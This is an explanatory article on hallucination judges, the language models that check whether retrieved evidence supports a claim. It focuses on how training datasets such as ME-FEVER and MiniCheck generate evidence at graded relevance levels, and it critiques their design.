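# Hallucination judges trained on evidence of graded relevance

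## What does a hallucination judge decide, and why does the relevance of its evidence matter?

A hallucination judge is a language model that reads a claim and some evidence, then returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim. A hallucination is text from a language model that sounds plausible but lacks support in its sources or conflicts with the facts. Developers use judges to screen a chatbot's answers, compare models and clean training data. Some judges return only a label, while others add a critique, which is a written explanation of how the evidence led to the verdict.

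A search system usually chooses the evidence a judge sees. Some of the passages it returns settle the claim, some only share its topic, and some are misleading. Researchers have tried to prepare judges for this mixture by training them on evidence that another language model has written at several levels of relevance.

### The verification pipeline

A long answer usually contains both true and false statements, so most systems break it up before checking it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual steps. A language model first splits each sentence of the answer into claims that a reader could check one at a time. A retrieval module then searches Wikipedia or the web for each claim and returns a handful of passages, called evidence pieces. The judge reads each claim with its evidence set and gives a verdict, and the system combines the verdicts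 into a score for the whole answer. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" yields two claims, each with its own search and verdict.

Even a short text can require many checks. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small judges, gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words. Each contains 26 to 41 claims, so checking each claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

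Some systems combine the steps. *EAVer* (2026) describes one trained model that groups related claims and decides for each group whether to search, since separate searches for related claims often fetch the same material. The three-step design is still common, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses it both to build training data and to score the finished models.

The judge comes at the end of the pipeline, which limits the errors it can correct. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) divides fact-checking into finding sources relevant to a claim and deciding what those sources establish. If the search misses the decisive passage, the judge cannot recover it.

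### Verdicts

The standard labels of supported, refuted and not enough information come from *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the introductions of Wikipedia pages, then altered many of them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the original sentence labeled each claim. If they labeled it supported or refuted, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

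The annotators had to judge from those sentences alone, without drawing on their own knowledge. For example, Thorne and colleagues recommended "not enough information" for the claim that Shakira is Canadian when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, give a more formal version of the three labels for checking a model's answer:

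- Supported: the evidence entails the central factual content of the answer.
- Refuted: the evidence contradicts at least one central factual claim in it.
- Insufficient: everything else, including a missing step in the reasoning, a passage on the right topic that lacks the needed fact, and a conflict that the evidence leaves open.

Some datasets label conflicting evidence separately. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, has a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) discusses AVeriTeC's entry for the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three language models read both parts and still returned "refuted", with an average confidence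 of 0.96. Distinguishing conflicting evidence from missing evidence matters in practice because another search may fill a gap, but no evidence was missing in a case like this one.

Many judges instead use only two labels, merging "refuted" and "not enough information" into "unsupported". *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for measuring factual consistency, converts FEVER this way. *MiniCheck* does the same with its own training data, on the grounds that contradictions are rare in the material it tests. The lost distinction matters little if the only question is whether to let a statement through. It matters more to an editor, because a refuted claim needs correcting, while an unverified one may only need a better source.

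Verification resembles an older task, natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides how the truth of one bears on the truth of the other. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 sentence pairs by asking crowd workers to write new captions from old ones. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", the caption "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be either (neutral). These relations correspond to supported, refuted and not enough information, so a model trained for inference can judge a claim by taking the evidence as its first sentence and the claim as its second. Entailment here is looser than in logic, because it requires only that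 a typical reader would conclude that the second sentence is most likely true.

An inference dataset supplies the evidence, often a single sentence, while a verification system has to find its evidence in a large collection and may have to combine several pieces. In FEVER, 16.82% of claims need more than one sentence of evidence. One such claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Checking it requires one Wikipedia page that locates the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank.

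### Faithfulness and factuality

A verdict of "supported" means that the evidence supports the claim, but the evidence itself may be wrong. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is support from the source a system was given or retrieved, from factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a summary detail that is factual but unfaithful to its source. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and one model's summary dated the election to 2016. The date is correct, but the article does not contain it. Over 90% of the details that summarizers of the time added from outside the article were wrong, so lack of support was a good warning sign of falsehood, at least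 in that setting.

A summary can also be faithful to its source while repeating a false claim. Models sometimes fail to summarize a claim faithfully when it conflicts with their beliefs. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one version and conflicted with it in the other. They asked 22 versions of language models for summaries. Every model was less faithful to the conflicting version, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points when the prompt asked directly for a summary, and some summaries reversed the source's claim without indicating the change. The experiment tested summarizers, so it does not measure how often judges make this error. But it shows that a model's beliefs can interfere with a task that depends only on a text's content, and judging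 support is such a task.

### Relevance, support and sufficiency

Suppose a judge has to check the claim "The architect of the Marlow Library died in Portugal". Both the library and its architect are invented. A search returns five passages:

- Inês Duarte designed the Marlow Library.
- Duarte died in Braga, a city in Portugal.
- The Marlow Library opened in 1974 and holds 200,000 books.
- Duarte retired to Braga, in Portugal, in 1998.
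- Duarte spent most of her career in Madrid, where Spanish architects hold a yearly memorial for her.

All five passages are relevant in the ordinary sense, since each concerns the library or its architect. But to support the claim, the evidence must establish it when taken as true. The passage about the opening date doesn't help to establish the claim. The passage about Duarte's death is not enough on its own, because it never mentions the library, but it establishes the claim when combined with the passage that names her as the designer.

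An evidence set as a whole is sufficient when it contains everything needed to settle a claim. Suppose the search had returned only the passage about the library's designer and the one about her retirement. Both help, because the first identifies the architect and the second makes a death in Portugal more likely. But the set is insufficient because Duarte could have died on a trip abroad, so the right verdict is "not enough information" even though the claim is true in the story. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) write in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that the label belongs to the pair of claim and evidence. The same claim can therefore deserve a different verdict when the evidence changes.

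This is a problem for judges that score passages separately and then combine the scores. *MiniCheck* accepts a claim if at least one document supports it, assuming every claim is simple enough to rest on a single document. That rule would give the wrong result for the library claim, because neither of the two decisive passages would count as supportive when scored as a separate document. *SURE-RAG* points out that taking the highest score can also wrongly favor acceptance when one passage looks supportive but a necessary step is missing. Averaging can underweight a decisive refutation, which supplies only a tenth of the average if the other nine passages are neutral.

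### Prompted and fine-tuned judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the claim, the evidence and written instructions. A fine-tuned judge, usually a much smaller model, has been trained further on examples of the task. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes systems of both types. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into facts, write search queries and judge the results, while VeriFastScore is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic data to extract and verify all the claims in an answer in roughly one pass. Small judges are attractive largely because they are cheaper. The best model in *MiniCheck*, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 on a collection of human-labeled datasets at about a four-hundredth of the cost.

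Judges are commonly trained in two ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model many inputs, each paired with the output it should have given. For a judge, the input is a claim and its evidence, and the output is the right verdict, often with a critique. The training adjusts the model's weights to make outputs of that kind more likely.

Preference training shows the model two outputs for the same input, one marked as better. It adjusts the weights to make the better output more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method of doing this.

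Prompted judges need no training data, but instructions alone do not determine how much evidence they require for a verdict. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested open models on scientific claims, for 50.4% of which the correct label was "not enough evidence". Qwen3 gave that label to 63.9% of the claims, Llama 3.1 to 60.0% and Mistral to 48.2%. Xu found the opposite fault in four other judges. On 150 AVeriTeC claims with conflicting evidence, they chose one side 21.3% to 48.0% of the time, even though the prompt defined the "conflicting" label in detail and demonstrated it three times.

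The two experiments suggest that a prompted judge may be too cautious or too ready to commit to a verdict. They use different models, claims and prompts, so they do not reveal one general bias. Fine-tuning on examples can set how readily a judge commits, so the choice of examples is important.

### Mixed evidence

A search engine that ranks passages by similarity of meaning always returns its top results, even when nothing in the collection answers the query. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave 12 language models questions with retrieved documents and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. On 300 questions with insufficient evidence, the models answered anyway in 40.0% to 99.3% of cases. Some models also refused to answer more than a quarter of the questions that the documents did answer.

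Irrelevant passages are harmful when they resemble an answer, but those on a completely different subject do little harm. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measures this harm by giving a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and telling it to abstain if the passage doesn't contain an answer. A passage's score is the probability that the model fails to abstain. One example pairs a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth with a passage that gives his eldest son's birth date, which has the right surname and the right type of date.

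Better search does not remove the problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that sorts the results again by relevance, made the irrelevant passages in the top positions even more so. Their explanation is that a passage the search system wrongly ranks as relevant is also likely to mislead the model that reads it. Highly distracting passages lowered accuracy even when the prompt also contained a passage with the correct answer. The models in these experiments were answering questions. A judge has the advantage of a fixed claim to test, but it reads the output of the same search systems.

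In the library example, the passage about Madrid is misleading in this way. It contradicts nothing and doesn't change the right verdict, but it suggests that Duarte died in Spain. A judge that gives all five passages equal weight could treat the memorial in Madrid as evidence against the report that she died in Braga. To reach the verdict for the right reason, a judge has to ignore the opening date, treat the retirement as a weak hint, recognize that someone who worked in Madrid could have died anywhere, and combine the two passages that settle the claim.

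Ordinary training data gives a judge little practice at this. FEVER pairs supported and refuted claims with the sentences that settle them, but it records no evidence for claims labeled "not enough information". To train their own system on that label, Thorne and colleagues had to add a sentence from the closest Wikipedia page or one drawn at random from all of Wikipedia. Graded evidence is meant to provide the missing practice. A language model writes additional passages at known relevance levels, and the judge learns from the mixture. *HALU-J* (Wang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with a dataset named ME-FEVER.

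## How is evidence written at several levels of relevance?

ME-FEVER is a version of FEVER that gives each claim several pieces of evidence instead of one. To build it, Wang and colleagues took claims that people had already labeled and surrounded the original evidence with passages meant to leave the correct verdict unchanged. Each claim keeps its FEVER label, so nobody has to annotate the larger evidence set, but this works only if the added passages don't change the correct verdict.

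### Building an evidence set

Each ME-FEVER instance begins with a FEVER claim, its label and a Wikipedia extract as the original evidence. ME-FEVER renames FEVER's labels, supported, refuted and not enough information, to true, false and neutral. The other passages fall into three relevance levels.

The lowest level is completely irrelevant evidence, which a real search might return because of a badly worded query or a gap in the collection. For each claim, Wang and colleagues picked two random passages from FEVER and checked by hand that they were unrelated to it.

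Partially irrelevant evidence shares the claim's subject but contributes little to checking it. GPT-4-Turbo wrote four paragraphs of this kind for each claim. Its prompt contained the claim, the original evidence and the label, and it set four conditions. Each paragraph had to:

- have the same subject as the claim
- avoid contradicting the original evidence
- neither support nor oppose the claim
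- be about as long as the original evidence, which the prompt describes as often seven or eight sentences.

The results were often short, so GPT-3.5-Turbo expanded them to about 150 words.

The top level, highly related evidence, contains the original extract and some misleading evidence. GPT-4-Turbo wrote three misleading paragraphs for each claim, again with the claim, the evidence and the label in its prompt. The rules about contradiction and length stayed the same. The paragraphs could not change whether the claim was correct, but each had to contain confusing information that would lead a reader to the opposite verdict, and the three had to mislead in different ways. The model also briefly explained what was misleading in each paragraph, and these explanations later helped in writing the critiques for training.

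The generator needs the label to follow these instructions. Given only a claim about the distance between two seas, it could not determine whether a misleading paragraph should make them seem close or far apart. For the partially irrelevant paragraphs, the label and the original evidence together show which facts to avoid. But giving the generator the label may leave traces of the answer in its writing.

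Despite the instructions, some of the misleading paragraphs conflicted with the claim's label. Wang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4-Turbo as a filter. They gave it the claim, its label and the new evidence, and asked whether the evidence changed the claim's correctness. They used a separate instruction for neutral claims. They do not report how many paragraphs failed this test.

The finished dataset has 3,901 instances, drawn from about 2% of FEVER's claims, with 2,663 for training and 1,238 for testing. Each instance has seven to nine pieces of evidence: two completely irrelevant, four partially irrelevant and one to three highly related.

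The count for the top level is hard to reconcile with the procedure, which would produce four pieces (three misleading paragraphs and the original extract). If the count includes the original, no set has more than two misleading paragraphs and some may have none. If it covers only the misleading paragraphs, some sets have ten pieces in total. It is therefore unclear how many claims come with misleading evidence. The paper also identifies the generator inconsistently, as GPT-4-Turbo in the description of the data and GPT-4o in the conclusion.

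### The Aegean Sea example

One instance in the paper concerns the claim "The Aegean Sea is far from the Black Sea", which has the label false. Its eight pieces of evidence appear in shuffled order:

| Piece | Content | Relevance level | Contribution to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Dardanelles and the Bosphorus connect the Aegean to the Marmara Sea and the Black Sea. | Highly related (original) | Refutes the claim by placing both seas on one short chain of waterways |
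| 2 | The Aegean was important to early European civilization, and Troy stood near its shores. | Partially irrelevant | Explains the sea's role in history but not its distance from another sea |
| 3 | Hayden Panettiere is an actress with a career in film and television. | Completely irrelevant | None |
| 4 | The Aegean lies between the Greek and Anatolian peninsulas and contains well-known islands. | Partially irrelevant | Locates the Aegean but not the Black Sea |
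| 5 | The name "Aegean" has several possible origins. | Partially irrelevant | Gives background on the name only |
| 6 | The Aegean has a certain depth and area, and ships and marine species use it. | Partially irrelevant | Gives the size of one sea, which doesn't determine its distance from the other |
| 7 | Judd Apatow is a film producer, writer and director. | Completely irrelevant | None |
| 8 | People in the past often perceived the two seas as distant points because of the importance of maritime trade. | Highly related (misleading) | Hints that the claim is true, but reports a perception and not a distance |

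Only piece 1 settles the claim, and the reader still has to use some judgment, because it mentions a connection but no distance, and "far" has no exact meaning. The FEVER guidelines allow for such judgment. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to ask whether the selected sentences gave them strong reason to believe a claim, or stronger reason to believe it was false.

Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was later trained further to become HALU-J, got this instance wrong. It returned "true", but its explanation never mentions the misleading piece. The explanation cites the connection in piece 1 and notes that the straits are narrow and that the seas are geographically close but not directly adjacent. This suggests that the model found the decisive passage but drew the wrong conclusion from it. An explanation may not reveal everything that influenced a verdict, but this one gives no sign that the extra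 evidence caused the error.

HALU-J returned "false" and assigned all eight pieces to the right levels. It described piece 8 as being about historical attitudes and not challenging the geography. However, its critique wrongly concluded that the partially irrelevant evidence confirms the Aegean's proximity to the Black Sea. None of those four paragraphs mentions the Black Sea, and HALU-J had correctly written earlier in the critique that they lack specific information about the two seas' relative positions.

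The generated paragraphs also contain errors. Piece 6 places the Calypso Deep in the northeastern Aegean, but it is in the Ionian Sea, on the other side of Greece. Piece 5 lists the town of Aegae twice, as two separate theories about the name. According to the paper's description, partially irrelevant paragraphs should not contradict known facts. The prompt's rule is weaker and forbids only contradictions with the original evidence, which piece 6 does not break. The mistake doesn't affect the label, since the trench's location has no bearing on the claim. But because of such errors, ME-FEVER can train a judge to compare a claim with a text, but not to recognize whether the text is accurate.

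Both highly related pieces are one sentence long, apart from the page title in front of the original, while the four partially irrelevant ones are roughly 100 to 120 words each. Only the partially irrelevant paragraphs went through the expansion step, so length could help a judge guess the level without using the meaning of the text.

### What the levels measure

Pieces 1 and 8 have the same relevance level, although piece 1 refutes the claim and piece 8 hints that it is true. Both are highly related because they discuss the relation between the two seas. The scale therefore measures how close a passage is to the claim's topic, not how much it supports or refutes the claim. If the scale ranked evidence by its value for the verdict, piece 1 alone would be at the top. Piece 8 would be no higher than the background paragraphs, and perhaps lower, because a judge that relied on it would reach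 the wrong verdict.

This limits how much sorting the evidence correctly helps a judge. Sorting identifies the passages to read closely, but the judge still has to work out which of them settles the claim. In the Aegean set, it can discard six of the eight pieces by topic alone and must then compare the remaining two.

The unrelated pieces are probably easy to discard. A search about the Aegean Sea would rarely return a biography of Judd Apatow, and Amiraz and colleagues found that passages on a completely different subject do little harm to language models anyway. There is also older evidence that a verifier can tolerate useless passages from related pages. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018) describes a system for FEVER that gave its verifier up to five retrieved sentences. Loosening the threshold for selecting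 a sentence reduced the share of selected sentences that were real evidence from 36.5% to 28.6%, but the accuracy of the verdicts hardly changed, going from 69.64% to 69.72%.

That experiment used short sentences and a much older type of model, so its results may not hold for a language model reading 150-word paragraphs. Still, they suggest that most of the difficulty in ME-FEVER should come from the misleading evidence.

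Wang and colleagues designed HALU-J to extract the useful portions of partially irrelevant evidence and ignore the rest. But they prompted GPT-4-Turbo to write "a useless piece of information" for this level, so a paragraph that follows the prompt has nothing useful to extract. The levels also have no natural place for evidence that favors the correct verdict without settling the claim, such as the architect's retirement to Portugal in the library example. That evidence is too informative for the partially irrelevant level, and it is not misleading.

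The paper's description of misleading evidence also differs from the prompt. In the description, a misleading paragraph should neither support nor refute the claim, but the prompt required each paragraph to make the reader believe the opposite of the right verdict. These aims conflict because FEVER counts a claim as supported when the evidence gives a reader strong reason to believe it. A paragraph that convinced most readers that the two seas were far apart would do what the prompt required, but read on its own it would also support the claim.

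Misleading evidence therefore has to be suggestive without being convincing. Piece 8, for example, says that people perceived the seas as distant, which could be true even if the seas were close. A paragraph that gave a large distance in miles would have been too convincing.

The printed prompt contains a fixed phrase stating that the claim is true, followed by slots for the actual label and its opposite. For a false claim, these instructions would contradict each other, which may be a mistake in the template. A neutral claim has no obvious opposite, so a paragraph could be written to mislead the reader toward either "true" or "false", and the paper does not explain which word filled the slot.

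Much depends on the filter, and it has weaknesses. The same model wrote and checked the misleading paragraphs, so whatever led it to make a mistake in writing could also lead it to miss that mistake in checking. The model also knew the right label during the check, while a judge has to work it out from the evidence. A reader who already knows that the Aegean is close to the Black Sea can easily dismiss a hint to the contrary. Wang and colleagues describe manually checking only one kind of evidence, the completely irrelevant passages, which needed checking least.

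An audit of a different dataset suggests how often such evidence can be mislabeled. For *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu and colleagues used automatic rules to collect passages that were closely related to a scientific claim but supposedly insufficient to settle it. Two annotators then examined 250 of them and found that in 10.8%, the passage actually supported or refuted the claim, or the example was ambiguous or invalid. Those passages came from real scientific abstracts, so the rate for generated paragraphs could be higher or lower, but an error rate of one in ten would justify manually checking a sample.

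The rules against contradiction require every generated paragraph to be consistent with the original evidence, so a set that follows them contains no real disagreement between sources. ME-FEVER therefore gives the judge little practice with conflicting evidence, such as the evidence on the claim about face masks and hypoxia, even though the judge's prompt includes a warning that some pieces may contradict each other.

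### Claims without enough information

The procedure assumes that every claim starts with original evidence, but FEVER claims labeled "not enough information" have no annotated evidence. Thorne and colleagues reserved the label for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute, so it describes a claim's relation to all of Wikipedia rather than to any particular passage.

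Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that each instance in FEVER contains one piece of highly related evidence. They do not explain where they found this evidence for the neutral claims.

A possible source is the version of FEVER that Nie and colleagues made for natural language inference, which needs a passage for every claim. For claims without annotated evidence, they trained their verifier on three to five sentences sampled at random from those their retrieval system selected. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the dataset, with each claim paired with a text and the three labels converted to entailment, neutral and contradiction.

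The format of Hugging Face's *nli fever* closely matches that of ME-FEVER. Many passages in *nli fever* begin with the title of the Wikipedia page, followed by a full stop with a space on either side. The original evidence about the Aegean Sea and the passage about Hayden Panettiere begin the same way. *nli fever* is therefore a plausible source for ME-FEVER, but the resemblance does not prove it.

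If ME-FEVER did use this version, its neutral claims started from evidence of very uneven quality. Some passages are good examples of insufficient evidence. For the claim that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100 in 2003, the passage confirms the chart position but not the year. Another passage seems to support its claim, that Afghanistan is the source of the Kushan dynasty, despite the neutral label. It describes the land as the source from which the Kushans and others rose to form empires. For other claims, including one that Marilyn Monroe worked with Warner Brothers, the evidence field is empty.

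The choice of sentences to accompany claims without annotated evidence affects what a verifier learns. Nie and colleagues trained the same verifier twice, changing only those sentences. One version used sentences from their own neural selector, and the other used sentences from TF-IDF, a simpler method that ranks sentences by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. With TF-IDF, the F1 score for "not enough information" fell from 63.3 to 56.3, and overall accuracy fell from 69.60% to 67.23%.

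Empty evidence is riskier still. Qiu and colleagues trained a verifier with a fixed marker in place of missing evidence, then tested it on 54 examples whose evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. It identified none of them as insufficient, while a verifier trained on closely related but insufficient passages identified 69.1%. An ME-FEVER evidence set would never be entirely empty, since it would still include the generated paragraphs about the claim's subject. But if only neutral claims lacked an original extract on that subject, the missing extract would reveal the label.

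Added text is also most likely to change the correct verdict when a claim is neutral. A true or false claim keeps the extract that settles it, so another paragraph about the same subject rarely changes the verdict. A neutral claim stays neutral only if none of the seven or more passages supplies the missing fact. For example, *nli fever* pairs the claim "Harold Ramis was a veteran" with a sentence describing Ramis as an actor, director, writer and comedian. GPT-4-Turbo would have to write four more paragraphs about Ramis, and a single invented detail about military service would make the claim supported. The partially irrelevant paragraphs did not go through the filter that Wang and colleagues describe, so nothing in the procedure would reliably catch such a detail.

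The prompts also use "neutral" differently. In the prompt for writing model critiques, it means that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. In the judge prompt's Aegean example, it means that the evidence supports part of the claim and leaves another part undetermined. The claim about "Beautiful" is neutral in both senses. The claim about Ramis fits the first sense much better, because the sentence about his career confirms no part of it.

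### One decisive piece

Many FEVER claims need several sentences of evidence, although Wang and colleagues describe FEVER as having a single piece of evidence for each claim. Thorne and colleagues report that 12.15% of claims need evidence from more than one Wikipedia page. The inference version, *nli fever*, joins the sentences into one passage. For example, checking the claim that Ryan Gosling has been to a country in Africa requires knowing that he traveled to Chad and that Chad is in Africa. The passage contains both facts, one after the other.

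A judge that receives this passage still has to combine the two facts, but it doesn't have to find them in separate pieces or notice that one is missing. The paragraphs that GPT-4-Turbo adds don't require this either, because under its instructions they must not support the claim. ME-FEVER therefore gives a judge practice at picking a decisive passage out of a mixed set, but little practice at combining separate passages, which the library example requires.

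## What other ways are there to make evidence that supports a claim only in part?

ME-FEVER leaves the decisive passage intact and adds other passages around it. Other methods change the decisive evidence itself, for instance by leaving out a fact that the claim depends on. The remaining evidence is on topic and helpful, but no longer enough to support the whole claim.

Evidence that only partly supports a claim is common in practice. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 234 answers from a system that cites retrieved passages, built on the open model Vicuna-13B. The citations fully supported 44.4% of the answers and partly supported another 24.8%. Irrelevant (12.0%) and contradictory (10.7%) citations were less common.

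### Leaving out a sentence

*MiniCheck* trains its small judges partly on documents with a deliberate gap. The method, claim-to-document generation, starts from about 400 Wikipedia claims and has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which must support it together but not separately.
3. GPT-4 writes a short news article that contains all the sentences but doesn't state the conclusions that follow from them.
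4. GPT-4 writes more articles from the same list, leaving out a different sentence each time.
5. GPT-3.5 merges the facts into every possible combination, and each of these subclaims is paired with each article.

One claim contains two facts, that more than 5,000 people from a migrant caravan are staying in the Tijuana Stadium and that the stadium can hold 3,000. According to the full article, the stadium held 1,500 spectators until a renovation doubled its capacity. GPT-4 wrote these details to fit the claim, so they may be false, but this doesn't affect the label.

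Two facts need four sentences, which gives one full article and four articles with a sentence missing. There are three subclaims: each fact alone and both together. Before any filtering, this makes 15 examples:

| Article | Over 5,000 people at the stadium | Capacity of 3,000 | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the size of the caravan | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
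| Without the camp at the stadium | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the original capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Without the renovation | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

*MiniCheck* prints four of these articles, and the one without the camp follows from the same rule. The full article supports all three subclaims, and each incomplete article supports only the fact that still has both its sentences. This gives 7 supported and 8 unsupported examples. A claim with *n* facts gives (2*n* + 1)(2ⁿ − 1) examples, so a claim with three facts gives 49.

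The examples are useful because they differ so little. All five articles concern the caravan and the stadium, so a judge can't get the label from the topic. One article supports a subclaim that another doesn't, so memorizing the claim doesn't help either. The judge has to check whether the article contains everything needed to support each fact. Length reveals little about the label, since the median article has 182 words in supported examples and 171 in unsupported ones.

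The design leaves one shortcut, a cue that helps a judge predict the label without checking the evidence. In the table, the combined claim is unsupported four times out of five, while each single fact is supported three times out of five. A judge that always accepted single facts and always rejected combined claims would be right 10 times out of 15 without reading an article.

Leaving out a sentence often doesn't remove the support for a fact. The remaining sentence may be enough on its own, or another part of the claim may supply the missing information. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the fact still follows from the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts. This check ruled out 53% of the incomplete articles. If two of the four incomplete articles in the stadium example passed, nine examples would remain and four of them (44%) would be unsupported, close to the 42% in the finished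 claim-to-document data.

GPT-4 checks this short list instead of the finished article because it judges short texts more accurately. But the check would miss an article in which GPT-4 had accidentally restored the missing information.

Some labels are also debatable. Three of the researchers labeled 40 of the claim-to-document examples without seeing the automatic labels, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels in 80% of cases, while the three annotators' first answers matched them in 85% on average. In one disputed example, the claim is that a couple married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the article only mentions that they lived there after the wedding.

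The prompt for writing sentence pairs may contribute to this. One of its four demonstrations uses the claim that several advertisers are considering halting their ads on the platform X. The first sentence in the pair says that some companies want to avoid platforms that don't address misinformation, and the second says that X has been criticized for its handling of false information. Together they make the claim plausible, but neither mentions an advertiser that is considering halting its ads on X. A judge trained on pairs like this could learn to treat a claim as supported when it is only a reasonable guess from the evidence.

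### Starting from a real document

Generated articles differ from the documents a judge will be used on, so *MiniCheck* adds examples made from about 300 real news articles. This method, document-to-claim generation, divides each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence, which serves as the claim. The method then removes one sentence at a time from the part, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the claim the remaining text supports. GPT-4 also checks each claim against the other two parts, since news articles often repeat important information.

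For example, according to one summary, production delays and postponed films could cost about $500 million at the 2024 box office. The part it summarizes gives a loss of perhaps $400 million from three large films and $100 million or more from smaller films, so a reader has to add the two. Another part of the article also supports the summary, with an estimate of $400 million to $600 million.

In claim-to-document generation, the plan for the article determines the label, and GPT-4 only filters out failures. In document-to-claim generation, GPT-4 assigns the label based on the text, so its mistakes go directly into the training data. Even so, the two methods' labels were about equally accurate in the human check, at 78%.

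A judge learns some of the same things from both kinds of data. The best *MiniCheck* judge lost 2.0 points on human-labeled test data when trained without the claim-to-document examples, 3.2 without the document-to-claim examples, and 14.8 without either.

The researchers also tested whether a simpler procedure would be enough. They had GPT-4 write a supporting article from one prompt and then edit it so that it supported only some of the claim. For the document-to-claim method, they had GPT-4 insert errors into the summaries. Judges trained on these simpler examples did poorly on held-out examples from the full methods, and one scored below chance. This test favors the full methods, because they also produced the test examples. But a judge trained on one full method did better on the other method's examples than any existing judge in the comparison, which suggests that judges learned something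 more general from the carefully constructed examples.

It is unclear how much text to remove. *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2025) varied the proportion of sentences kept from the original documents and found that the best proportion differed between subsets of the data.

### Changing the claim instead

Another way to create partial support is to keep the document and add something to the claim. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) did this with long documents such as medical papers, government reports and meeting transcripts. GPT-4o summarized each document and wrote claims that the summary supported. It then made two kinds of faulty claim from each supported claim. An unverifiable claim adds plausible details that the document lacks, but the document still supports the rest of the claim. A contradictory claim conflicts with the document, for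 example through a negation or a wrong name.

Training on an even mix of the two faults improved judges more than training on unverifiable claims alone. This is a reason not to rely only on gaps in the evidence, although the overall gains in verification were modest and not always consistent.

Elaraby and Maheswari also compared simple claims with claims that connect several facts. They took one method of writing connected claims from *FactCG* (2025), which extracts a graph of entities and relations from a document, selects a linked part of the graph and has a language model write a claim about it. For a report on US senators' office budgets, a simple claim was that staff pay makes up about 90% of spending. The connected version added that staff pay is therefore the largest category. Connected claims gave better results than simple ones and generalized better to other kinds of data.

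In *SynClaimEval*, three annotators checked the labels already assigned to 540 of the simple claims and agreed with 97% to 99% of those labels, depending on the type. This isn't directly comparable to the 80% agreement in *MiniCheck*, where annotators had a harder test because they had to choose a label without seeing the automatic one.

### Swapping answers and editing graphs

Question-answering datasets are another source of training evidence, because they already contain questions, correct answers and passages that support the answers. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, used them to train AttrScore, a judge that decides whether a cited reference supports an answer. It has three labels:

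- Attributable: the reference fully supports the answer.
- Extrapolatory: the reference lacks the information needed to confirm the answer.
- Contradictory: the answer conflicts with the reference.

The labels attributable, extrapolatory and contradictory correspond closely to supported, not enough information and refuted. An original question, answer and passage make an attributable example. Yue and colleagues made contradictory examples by replacing the answer, or the matching words in the passage, with something similar. They made extrapolatory examples by searching for another passage on the question that did not contain the correct answer.

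One question is which apostle had a thorn in his side, and the correct answer is Paul. Changing the answer to Phillip, or changing Paul to John in the passage, makes the two contradict each other. The extrapolatory version pairs the correct answer with an encyclopedia entry about the Old English letter thorn.

That entry is much easier to reject than the insufficient evidence a judge meets in practice. One answer that Yue and colleagues used for testing, from the search engine New Bing, stated that people in the early 1800s believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhea. The reference attributed these benefits to tomatoes and mentioned that a doctor had published recipes for tomato ketchup in pill form. The correct label was extrapolatory, but GPT-4 chose attributable.

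Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated errors may be too simple and too uniform. In a manual check of 50 simulated test examples, only 84% had the right label. Because the method replaces a whole answer or a whole passage, it also cannot directly produce evidence that supports only part of an answer.

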